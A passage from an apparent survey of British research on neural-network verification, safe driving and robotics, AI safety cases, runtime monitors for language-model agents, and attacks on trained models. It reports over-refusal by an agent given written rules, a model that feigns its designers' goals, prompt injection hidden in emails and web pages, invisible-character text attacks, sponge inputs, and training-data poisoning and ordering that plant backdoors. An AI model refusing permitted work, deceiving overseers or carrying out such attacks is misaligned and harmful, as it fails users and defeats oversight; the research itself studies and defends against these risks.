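| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

On the full range, the bound is 2 and the proof fails because the method does not account for both neurons depending on the same $x$. A total of 2 would need $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once. Splitting the range at zero fixes this. In each half, one neuron is off and the bound falls to 1, so the two halves together prove the claim for every $x$.

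The number of cases can grow exponentially, because each neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split. With $n$ such neurons, there can be $2^n$ cases. Ten neurons give 1,024 cases, and fifty give about $10^{15}$, which would take 36 years to check at a million cases per second. Even a small image classifier has thousands of neurons. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) attributes this growth to the problem being NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, verifiers try to avoid the worst case by getting better bounds from each case or choosing better splits.

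### Imperial's constraints and symbolic intervals

Lomuscio's group at Imperial worked on both. Its verifier Venus, by Panagiotis Kouvaros and Lomuscio, writes the network as a set of linear constraints. A ReLU isn't linear, but it becomes linear once an on-off switch $a$ fixes which side of zero its input $z$ is on. If $z$ lies between a negative lower bound $l$ and a positive upper bound $u$, the output $v$ satisfies

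$$v \ge 0, \quad v \ge z, \quad v \le ua, \quad v \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $v = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $v = 0$. A standard optimisation program can then search for an input that breaks the property, and if none satisfies the constraints, the property holds. Venus also looks for dependencies between neurons. In the worked example, a positive input to one neuron means a negative input to the other, so Venus can skip the case where both are on.

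VeriNet, by Patrick Henriksen and Lomuscio, gets more out of each bound by using symbolic intervals. These keep the bounds as formulas in $x$ instead of plain numbers. For $x$ between −1 and 1, two parallel lines enclose the first neuron's output:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)$$

The upper line for the other neuron is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)$. Adding the two upper lines cancels $x$ and leaves $y \le 1$, which proves the claim without splitting. The lines are still approximations. At $x = 0$ each upper line allows an output of 0.5 where the true value is 0, and in a deep network such gaps build up from layer to layer. When the bounds are too loose to settle a property, VeriNet splits a neuron and tries again, choosing the neuron partly by how much the split would tighten the bounds in later layers. It also searches directly for counterexamples, since a single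 one disproves the property.

### Oxford's branch and bound

Pawan Kumar's group at Oxford concentrated on the splitting. Rudy Bunel, Kumar, Philip Torr and others argued in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) that the existing verifiers were all special cases of branch and bound, a general method from optimisation. A branch-and-bound program calculates a bound for the whole problem. If the bound settles the question, the program stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and repeats this on each part. It can avoid most of the $2^n$ cases because it never splits a part that a bound has settled.

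Putting the verifiers in one framework let the researchers compare them experimentally for the first time, and showed that the calculation of bounds, the choice of what to split and the order of splitting could be improved separately. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) addressed the choice of what to split. Halving the range of an input works well for a network with five inputs, but halving each of 3,072 brightness values once produces $2^{3072}$ parts. Bunel, Lu and colleagues' strategy of splitting on ReLUs could handle image networks on which earlier methods often failed. They still described existing methods as far from scaling to realistic networks.

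Alessandro De Palma, Florian Jaeckle and Kumar developed the group's competition tool, OVAL. It estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound, and uses a GPU to work on many parts at once. It also switches between looser and tighter bounds, because tighter bounds take longer to calculate but require fewer splits.

### The competitions

An annual competition began in 2020, and from 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of about equal cost. In 2021 a tool earned 10 points for most correct answers and lost 100 for a wrong one, and each set of problems counted equally towards the total. These are the British results in four of the competitions, beside those of the American-led tool alpha-beta-CROWN:

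| Year | alpha-beta-CROWN | VeriNet (Imperial) | OVAL (Oxford) | Other British tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1st, 779 points | 2nd, 701 | Joint 3rd, 582 | Venus (Imperial), 7th, 189 |
| 2022 | 1st, 1,275 | 3rd, 892 | Did not enter | None |
| 2025 | 1st | Did not enter | Did not enter | None |
| 2026 | 1st, 2,344 | Did not enter | Did not enter | Bright (Kent), 7th, 1,000.5 |

Totals from different years aren't comparable, because the number of problem sets changed. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports the 2021 results. OVAL shared third place with ERAN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, because their order depended on how the organisers measured start-up time and handled disagreements between tools. VeriNet settled 717 problems, compared with the winner's 766. The winner, ERAN and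 OVAL all used a GPU, but VeriNet didn't. The organisers judged none of VeriNet's or OVAL's answers wrong.

A year later VeriNet did use a GPU but fell to third, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). MN-BaB, a new tool from ETH Zurich, came second. The top three all combined linear bounds with branch and bound, so by then the leading groups had settled on much the same design.

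Part of that design came from Oxford. In its 2021 entry, the alpha-beta-CROWN team cited the 2018 conference version of the 2017 Oxford paper as its source for branch and bound. The team cited it again in 2022 and 2026, both times introducing branch and bound with the words "Most importantly". The method for calculating bounds, which gives the tool its name, was the team's own. Oxford also borrowed from the American team, using its Beta-CROWN bounds in OVAL's 2021 entry. The citations are good evidence that Oxford supplied the branch-and-bound framework, but they don't show how much of alpha-beta-CROWN's speed came from it, and the American team put a lot of work into making the bounds fast on GPUs.

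British teams no longer appeared in the rankings by 2025, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, none from an Imperial or Oxford team. Kent entered Bright, built by Elena Botoeva and Max Peeperkorn. Botoeva had earlier written one of the papers behind Imperial's Venus with Lomuscio and others.

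The problems also draw on the older groups' work. One 2026 problem set uses six image classifiers trained with a method that Bunel, De Palma, Kumar and Lomuscio published with two others in 2024. Their paper brought together the Oxford and Imperial lines of research.

Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 97% of the winner's score. Researchers at Stony Brook University in New York built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. A group that wants to return to the competition may therefore need to do less programming than VeriNet or OVAL required.

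### How large a network?

The largest network with a listed size in the 2026 competition is VGG16, the same 138-million-parameter classifier that the Oxford team tried in 2016. The problems are harder now because competitors have to prove a property for every point in a continuous region, which in some problems lets all 150,528 input values vary. DLV changed a small selection of values in steps.

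Frontier models have grown much larger over the same period. OpenAI's GPT-3, a frontier model in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG16, and companies have mostly kept the sizes of their later models secret. The difference in size understates the difficulty, because language models are transformers, a design that is harder to verify than VGG16's. The image-classifying transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each, so GPT-3 is more than two million times larger. The alpha-beta-CROWN team deliberately made them small and replaced one standard component with an easier one. Work on language models has started, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on calculating bounds for large GPT models, from the team behind another competitor, NeuralSAT.

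Besides size, accuracy is an obstacle, because networks trained to be easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Two of the six classifiers trained with the method by Bunel, De Palma and the others share a basic design and were built for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, one network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could prove 66.0% both correct and robust. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the other network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

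The proofs also depend on the software that produces them. Verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round, so a result close to the boundary can change with the order of the arithmetic. Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In 2026 the competition's organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They hope eventually to require a proof that separate software can check, which would remove much of the need to trust the verifier.

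### Is closeness the right thing to prove?

Even if verifiers could handle a frontier model, local robustness would be a poor measure of safe behaviour in a general-purpose model, because it relies on closeness to a known input. Adding the word "not" to a request can reverse the right answer, so the model should not have to answer both versions the same way. Two requests for the same dangerous instructions may share almost no words, so a proof about one does not cover the other. A model that reliably gives out those instructions, however the user adjusts the request, also counts as locally robust.

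The regions can be tiny even for images. In one 2026 problem set for a robot's camera, the regions cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees, so a robot crossing a room would leave one almost at once.

Marzari and colleagues make a related complaint that yes-or-no properties are often too strict or too lax. Confusing a stop sign with a yield sign counts as a failure just as confusing it with a 50 mph limit does, although the car would still be careful after the first mistake. They propose grouping the answers by how dangerous a confusion would be, so that a verifier can prove that a network stays within the group of critical signs. This helps when somebody can list the possible answers and rank the mistakes, but nobody has such a list for a chatbot writing free text.

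Besides closeness, a verifier can prove that a network meets a specification, if it has one. The best example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, and researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2021 VeriNet and OVAL each settled 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 138 and found inputs that violated it in the other 47.

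Other problem sets go beyond local robustness. One requires proofs about controllers that hold for every state the system can be in, not just those near examples, although the systems have only two to six state variables. Another comes from the aerospace company Collins, which wants evidence that certification authorities might accept for networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. Some properties in this set require a prediction to stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings stay within theirs.

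Another reply is to verify a component that guards a larger model. In the safeNLP problems, a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers reword each sentence in several ways and use a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing these lists. They suggest that verified classifiers like this could screen inputs to larger systems.

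This is much more practical than verifying the larger system, but the proof covers only what happens after the language model has produced its 30 numbers. If a user's phrasing produces numbers outside every box, the guarantee doesn't apply. Even when the filter correctly recognises a request, the larger model still has to answer it, so the case for safety also depends on what engineers do with the filter's output.

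## How did British departments try to make robots and vehicles safe?

A proof about a network that reads traffic signs doesn't cover what the car does after reading them. At Edinburgh, Subramanian Ramamoorthy, a roboticist, and Stefano Albrecht worked with the driverless-car company Five AI, where both also held posts, on predicting where other drivers are going and choosing a manoeuvre.

### Inferring other drivers' goals

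Driverless cars tend to be overcautious, and may wait at a roundabout until every other car has gone. A human driver sees a car move to the outer lane and slow down, concludes that it is about to leave, and pulls out. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, set out to automate this inference. Their system, IGP2, assumes that every driver wants to reach one of a few places, such as the exits of a junction, and gets there by a sequence of standard manoeuvres: following the lane, changing lane, turning, giving way or stopping. It works as follows:

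1. List the places each nearby car could be heading for.
2. For each place, search for the best route from the car's first observed position. The score $\hat{r}$ rewards short journeys, smooth driving and a safe distance from the car in front.
3. Search for the best route that begins with what the car has actually done, and call its score $\bar{r}$.
4. Compare the two scores. The likelihood of the observed driving $s$, if the goal is $G$, is

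$$L(s \mid G) = e^{\bar{r} - \hat{r}}$$

5. Combine the likelihoods with the starting probabilities of the goals to get an updated probability for each.
6. Simulate the next few moves 30 times, drawing a goal and route for every other car according to these probabilities, and choose the manoeuvre that scores best.

Suppose a car on a roundabout has moved to the outer lane and slowed down. If it is leaving at the next exit, the best route might score −10 and its actual route −10.2, so the likelihood is $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. If it is staying on, the best route might score −8 and its actual route −11, because slowing down wasted time, so the likelihood is $e^{-3}$, or 0.05. With equal starting probabilities, the car is now 94% likely to be leaving. An engineer can follow the reasoning afterwards because each prediction rests on a manoeuvre that would make no sense for the other goals.

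Albrecht and his co-authors tested IGP2 in simulation, with 100 versions of each of four scenarios. They compared it with a version that planned only for each driver's likeliest goal, a planner that assumed other cars would keep a constant speed, and a cautious planner that always waited for traffic with priority. These are the average driving times in seconds:

| Scenario | IGP2 | Likeliest goal only | Constant speed | Cautious |
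|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car that is about to exit | 5.97 | 5.99 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Entering a road at a junction | 7.24 | 7.23 | 9.80 | 12.89 |
| Entering a roundabout | 8.54 | 8.36 | 10.49 | 10.90 |
| Merging into a queue | 10.83 | 10.40 | 12.83 | 16.78 |

The table shows time saved rather than safety. In a test more relevant to safety, another car slowed down as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerated straight on. The planner that considered only the most likely goal had collisions in 2% to 3% of these runs. IGP2 had none, because its simulations had included the less likely goals. Oxford's work on uncertainty in driving models supported the same conclusion, but the difference between a few collisions and none is weak evidence.

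The tests were also easier than real driving, because the simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 used to explain their behaviour. Real drivers do things that are not on the list, such as reversing. The part that recognises another car's current manoeuvre was simulated, and it always gave the correct manoeuvre a probability of 90%.

The Edinburgh group later addressed some of these gaps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, a method called GOFI also infers whether objects are hidden from the car's view. Another method, GRIT, recognises goals with decision trees that people can read and software can verify, and the group tested it on recorded vehicle movements. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) builds on IGP2 to explain the car's decisions in ordinary sentences.

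### Teaching a robot to obey a logical rule

IGP2's engineers wrote its manoeuvres, so they know in advance everything the car might try. A reinforcement learning agent finds its own behaviour by pursuing reward, and a designer who wants it to obey a rule has to build the rule into the reward. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, did this at Oxford with linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always". For a robot on a grid with a target $t$ and an unsafe area $u$, one of their rules is

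$$\Diamond t \;\wedge\; \Box(t \to \Box t) \;\wedge\; \Box(u \to \Box u)$$

The robot must eventually reach the target and stay there once it arrives. Under the last part of the rule, a robot in the unsafe area remains there for ever, so it can never reach the target. Any path through the unsafe area therefore breaks the rule.

A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as events occur. A simplified version has three states: searching, arrived and trapped. The agent keeps a separate estimate of each move's future reward for every combination of grid square and automaton state. It receives a reward only when the automaton registers success. The automaton also records what the robot has already done. If the rule is to visit a depot and then the target, the best move from a square depends on whether the robot has been to the depot.

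In a version of the video game Pac-Man, the agent had to collect two pieces of food without touching a ghost. After almost 20,000 games, it had a stable way of winning in about 25 steps. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning, won only occasionally.

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening proved that the method finds a policy that satisfies the rule if one exists, but they counted a policy as satisfying a rule if it had any chance above zero of obeying it. Their stronger theorem states that the best policy also makes that chance as high as possible, but this depends on how the agent values later rewards. In their experiments, they multiplied a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay. Suppose a ten-step route always succeeds, while a two-step route past the unsafe area succeeds 60% of the time. The safe route is worth $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35, and the risky one $0.6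 \times 0.9^2$, or 0.49, so the agent chooses the risky route. With a factor of 0.99, it would choose the safe route (0.90 against 0.59).

The agent can enter the unsafe area while it is learning, which is harmless in a simulation but not on a road. Hasanbeig and colleagues contrast their method with shielding, in which a separate program blocks unsafe moves during and after training. They point out that the shield then has to stay on permanently, a drawback that seems acceptable for a real vehicle. Researchers have kept using the logic, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adopts the same type of automaton.

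### Checking decisions separately from control

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues at Liverpool (both later moved to Manchester) had a different aim, which was to prove things about the program that makes a vehicle's decisions. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, separated this program from the software that handles steering, speed and sensors. The decision-maker works with explicit goals, plans and beliefs, where a belief is a stored statement such as "it is safe to accelerate". They then replaced a claim about the world with a claim about beliefs:

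$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

The claim to be proved changes from "nothing bad ever happens" to "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening." A tool called a model checker can test the new claim by running the actual program through every combination of incoming beliefs, without a model of the road. Checking a cruise-control program this way proved that the car accelerates only when the agent believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

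Dennis and colleagues studied a simulated rescue robot searching a grid of nine squares. They proved that if the robot never believed it had seen a person, it would eventually believe it had visited every square. This proof covered only the robot's beliefs. To prove that the robot would actually find somebody, they had to assume that its sensors and motors worked correctly and that the person stayed still. They saw stating these assumptions openly as an advantage of the method, because a detailed model of the world tends to hide them in code.

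Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the approach to convoys in which a person drives the front vehicle and the rest follow automatically. They proved, for instance, that a vehicle never starts changing lane to join without believing that the leader has agreed. Checking the decision program took around 12 hours. A separate timing check, on a simplified model of a leader and three followers, took under three seconds and showed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The decision program also drove their simulated vehicles, but it left out the procedures for coping with delayed messages because adding them made it too large for the model checker to verify anything.

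None of these systems had learned parts, but the same split works for a car that uses a neural network for vision. The network supplies beliefs and the verified program acts on them. If the network misses a pedestrian, the program can accelerate into them without violating any of the properties proved about it. The proof rules out accidents caused by bad decisions from correct information, but engineers need other evidence that the network's information is correct.

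### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

In 2020 the government's main research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), brought much of this field into one programme. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* gives the total as £33 million and the aim as autonomous systems that society can trust and use, which meant including lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. Horizon's *Nottingham experts join drive to establish Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* reports that £12 million went to a coordinating hub, which Southampton led with Nottingham and King's College London. The research itself took place in six "nodes":

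| Node | Host university | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Shane Windsor |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | Subramanian Ramamoorthy |
| Resilience | York | Radu Calinescu |
| Security | Lancaster | Neeraj Suri |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt | Helen Hastie |
| Verifiability | Leicester | Mohammad Reza Mousavi |

The University of Southampton (2020) had expected seven nodes, including one on responsibility, but UKRI's list does not include that node. The Heriot-Watt node received £3 million and involved Imperial and Manchester, according to National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems*. The programme's definition of an autonomous system covered software as well as robots, but its announcements mostly gave driverless cars, drones and robots as examples. No node had alignment or general-purpose AI as its theme.

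### Safety cases

York's speciality was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out how to build one for a machine learning component in six stages, from defining what the component must do to checking it in the finished system. Much of the work is making requirements precise enough to test. In their example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position, so the network must draw a box around each person that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied the method to emergency braking for pedestrians and counted 34 pieces of safety evidence that it requires. AMLAS doesn't cover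 how to produce the safety requirements for the whole vehicle, which someone else must supply before the process starts.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change during the system's life. A braking system nearly meets these conditions, but a general-purpose AI agent that can write software, send email and spend money does not, because its hazards depend on what each user asks it to do.

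AI companies have nevertheless taken up safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. All three work at York, and Habli also co-wrote AMLAS. They object that safety cases for frontier models concentrate on tests shortly before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because test flights didn't crash. Their worked example covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its designers' goals. In it, they call for evidence from training, release and use.

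They concede that it is unclear which hazards a frontier safety case should include, and they expect formal methods to have difficulty with general-purpose networks. The structure of a safety argument for cars therefore carries over more easily than the evidence used to support it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause harm from arguments that outside controls prevent it or that the model can be trusted. As models become more capable, it gets harder to argue that they are unable to cause harm, so safety cases rely more on controls.

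### Runtime rules for software agents

One such control is a program that checks each action before it happens, like a shield in reinforcement learning. Wang, Poskitt and Sun applied such rules to agents that run code, to robots and to driverless cars in *AgentSpec* (2025). Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo wrote theirs in a version of the temporal logic that the Oxford group used, in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026). Each rule becomes an automaton that tracks the agent's tool calls, the commands a language model uses to operate other software. If a rule requires approval before a refund and the agent tries to pay first, the automaton blocks the payment and sends the agent instructions on what to do instead.

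They tested the monitor on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor raised the share of forbidden tasks on which the agent correctly held back from 32% to 98%, while the share of permitted tasks it completed fell from 91% to 90%. When the rules were put in the agent's instructions instead, it held back on 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones, because it refused too much. With a weaker model, the written instructions prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the monitor still prevented 98%. Kamath and colleagues, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), report complete compliance on several benchmarks with a related method.

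These results are good evidence that runtime rules work for language-model agents. They are weak evidence of British influence, because Xiao and colleagues say they were inspired by contract-based design, a method from systems engineering.

Customer service suits the method unusually well because the company has already written down its procedures. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo also tested the monitor on recorded attacks in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The version that had not learned from the attacks reduced the success rate against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. Some of these made the agent put the attacker's text in its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose details were legitimate, so the monitor had nothing to flag. Agents with command-line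 access pose another problem, because they can delete a file in many ways and a rule that names one command will miss the others.

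## What did research on attacks show about trained models?

An attacker can tamper with a machine learning system's training or alter its inputs once it is in use, for example by hiding instructions in an email that a software agent will read. British groups studied both kinds of attack. The most varied work came from Cambridge's computer security group, where Ross Anderson, Ilia Shumailov, Nicholas Boucher and their colleagues applied ideas from computer security to neural networks.

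### Attacks on image labelling

Most early research on adversarial examples used networks that give a whole picture one label. At Oxford, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested networks that label every pixel, which a driverless car needs in order to tell road from pavement. They compared eight designs on internet photographs and road scenes. Their simplest attack works out whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the network's loss $L$, then moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

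$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Changing brightness by at most $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale of 0 to 255 caused errors in every network. Among the networks tested on internet photographs, PSPNet was the most accurate on unaltered images, but Deeplab v2, which processes each image at several sizes, scored higher than PSPNet at every strength of attack. Size was also a poor guide to robustness, since a 1.5-megabyte network was affected about as much as one of 513 megabytes until the changes became large enough to see. An engineer who chose a car's vision system by its accuracy alone could therefore pick the more fragile one, although no network did well against the strongest attacks.

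### Inputs that waste energy and time

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, looked for inputs of normal length that make a network use as much energy and time as possible. Language models are vulnerable because they split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and do more work for each extra token. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, or seven if one letter is mistyped, and a 16-character string of alternating letters and slashes becomes 16. Long outputs take even more work, since a translation model has to run again for every token it produces.

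The researchers generated their examples with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random inputs, measures the time or energy each one takes, keeps the 10% that take the most, and mixes and mutates them to make the next generation. On three translation models, these inputs raised a GPU's energy use by a factor of 26 to 31. On two tests where the model only had to classify sentences, the factor was at most slightly above two. Image classifiers do much the same calculations for every picture, so they used only 1% to 3% more energy on a simulated chip that saves power by skipping zeros.

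The team also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing anything about its design. With inputs of 50 characters, they raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The 6,000-fold increase may overstate the extra computation. Ordinary sentences took at least 50 milliseconds on the researchers' own hardware, and they suspected that Azure's normal time was so short because it stored earlier answers. Even so, a six-second delay is a fault in a commercial service. The researchers told Microsoft, and the two teams added sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

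The proposed defence is to measure how much time or energy ordinary inputs take and stop any calculation that uses far more. This would protect a phone's battery, but a car's vision system can't just return an error message, so its engineers have to design for the slowest case.

Later researchers found ways around such a limit. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) planted the effect during training, so that every input took more energy and time to process. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, lists attacks on object detectors and on networks that adjust how much they compute for each input. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends the attack to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Language models that reason at length before answering probably have the same weakness, since the amount of computation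 they use varies so much from one question to the next.

### Text that people and machines read differently

Computers store text as numerical codes, and different codes can look identical on a screen. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used this to mislead language systems without visibly changing the text. They tried four kinds of alteration: invisible characters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, codes that change the display order, and codes that delete neighbouring text. In one example, a reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the French translation gives the account as 4321.

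They tested five open-source models and three commercial services, and each was vulnerable to at least three of the four alterations. These are some of the effects, with up to five alterations per text:

| Task | System | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting abusive comments | IBM's open-source classifier | Performance fell by up to 75% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Facebook's open-source model | Attacker got the chosen answer up to 80% of the time |
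| Finding names in text | Model hosted by Hugging Face | Attacker got the chosen label up to 90% of the time |
| Recognising emotions | Model hosted by Hugging Face | Attacker got the chosen answer up to 79% of the time |

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or the two Hugging Face models, perhaps because the software that prepares their text ignores such characters. The researchers tested three commercial services, Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and Google's abuse detector Perspective, on only 20 to 50 sentences each to limit costs and disruption. Attacks made for one translation service also worked on the other.

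Search engines had the same problem. Google returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life" and none once the researchers added 250 invisible characters. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later manipulated results on both Google and Bing. Part of the Cambridge work had a precedent in *Fall of Giants* (2021), which reported on invisible characters and commercial text services two months before *Bad Characters*.

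This weakness is easier to repair than most. A service can strip out invisible characters, or turn the text into a picture and read it back with character-recognition software. The second method stopped every attack on the Facebook translation model except some that used lookalike letters, though it lowered the model's translation score on ordinary text by 6.2%.

### Poisoned training data

Many companies train models on data from the public, such as emails that users have marked as spam. At Imperial, Luis Muñoz-González, Emil Lupu and others worked with the University of Cagliari on how much damage a few malicious examples could do. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, described the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

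$$\max_{x_c}\; L(D_{val}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\, \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\, w)$$

The attacker adds a labelled example to the training data, chosen to make the trained model do as badly as possible on a set of clean examples. This is difficult because each change to the added example means training the model again. The team's method trains for a limited number of steps, then works back through them to calculate how a small change to the added example would have altered the result. It recalculates the earlier weights on the way back, so it does not need to store them.

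On a spam filter, poisoning 15% of the training data raised the error rate of two simple classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. On handwritten digits, poisoning less than 4% of the data raised a simple classifier's error rate on the digit 8 from about 20% to 50%, mostly by making it read 8s as 3s. Ten poisoned examples among 1,000 raised a simple classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3% but barely affected a convolutional network, the standard design for images. Muñoz-González and colleagues thought this might mean that deep networks resist poisoning better, but they had run only one small experiment on a deep network.

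In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needed hardly changed with the size of the dataset, whereas earlier studies had assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training data. A number of documents that was enough for the smallest dataset would make up about one-fortieth as large a share of the largest. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task.

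The two results are compatible. The Imperial team tried to make a network perform worse overall, which means overcoming the effect of all the good training examples. The 2025 study concerned backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. Ordinary training data rarely contain anything to correct them. Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with a frontier model, but this attack requires poisoning a smaller share of the training data as datasets grow.

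### The order of the data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, damaged models without adding or changing any data. A training program usually shows a network its examples in small random groups, called batches, and adjusts the weights after each one. If $\eta$ is the size of the adjustments and $\theta_1$ the starting weights, the weights after $N$ batches are roughly

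$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

The first sum is the same in any order, but the second combines each batch with the ones before it, so somebody who controls the order can influence the result. The researchers trained a small model of their own on the same data, used it to estimate each example's difficulty, and sorted the examples by that estimate.

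On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network normally reached 90.5% accuracy. Reordering whole batches reduced this to 78% to 80%, and sorting the individual examples reduced it to nearly the level of random guessing. Interfering in only one of 100 passes through the photographs still lowered the final accuracy by three percentage points. Reordering whole batches had less effect on a model that classified news articles, changing its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

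The team's backdoor is more worrying than a collapse in accuracy, which an engineer would notice, because it left accuracy on ordinary images about normal. To create it, the researchers picked genuine training images that would change the weights in almost the same way as images containing a trigger. One trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 69% to 91% of the time when they had access to the model, and 49% to 68% when they did not. Another trigger, made of white lines, worked only 16% to 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers recommend that developers keep evidence of how they randomised their data, as cryptographers do with random numbers.

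### What the attacker needs

These results differ a good deal in what they demand of an attacker:

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Attacker's control | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | The whole model | Pixels of an input | Research models |
| Sponge examples | The whole model, or only response times | An input | Research models and Azure's translator |
| Disguised text | Only the system's outputs | Codes behind an input | Research models and services from Google and Microsoft |
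| Poisoned data (Imperial) | Training data, and usually the type of model | Up to about 15% of training examples | Small research models |
| Data order | Nothing in advance | The software that supplies training data | Small research models |

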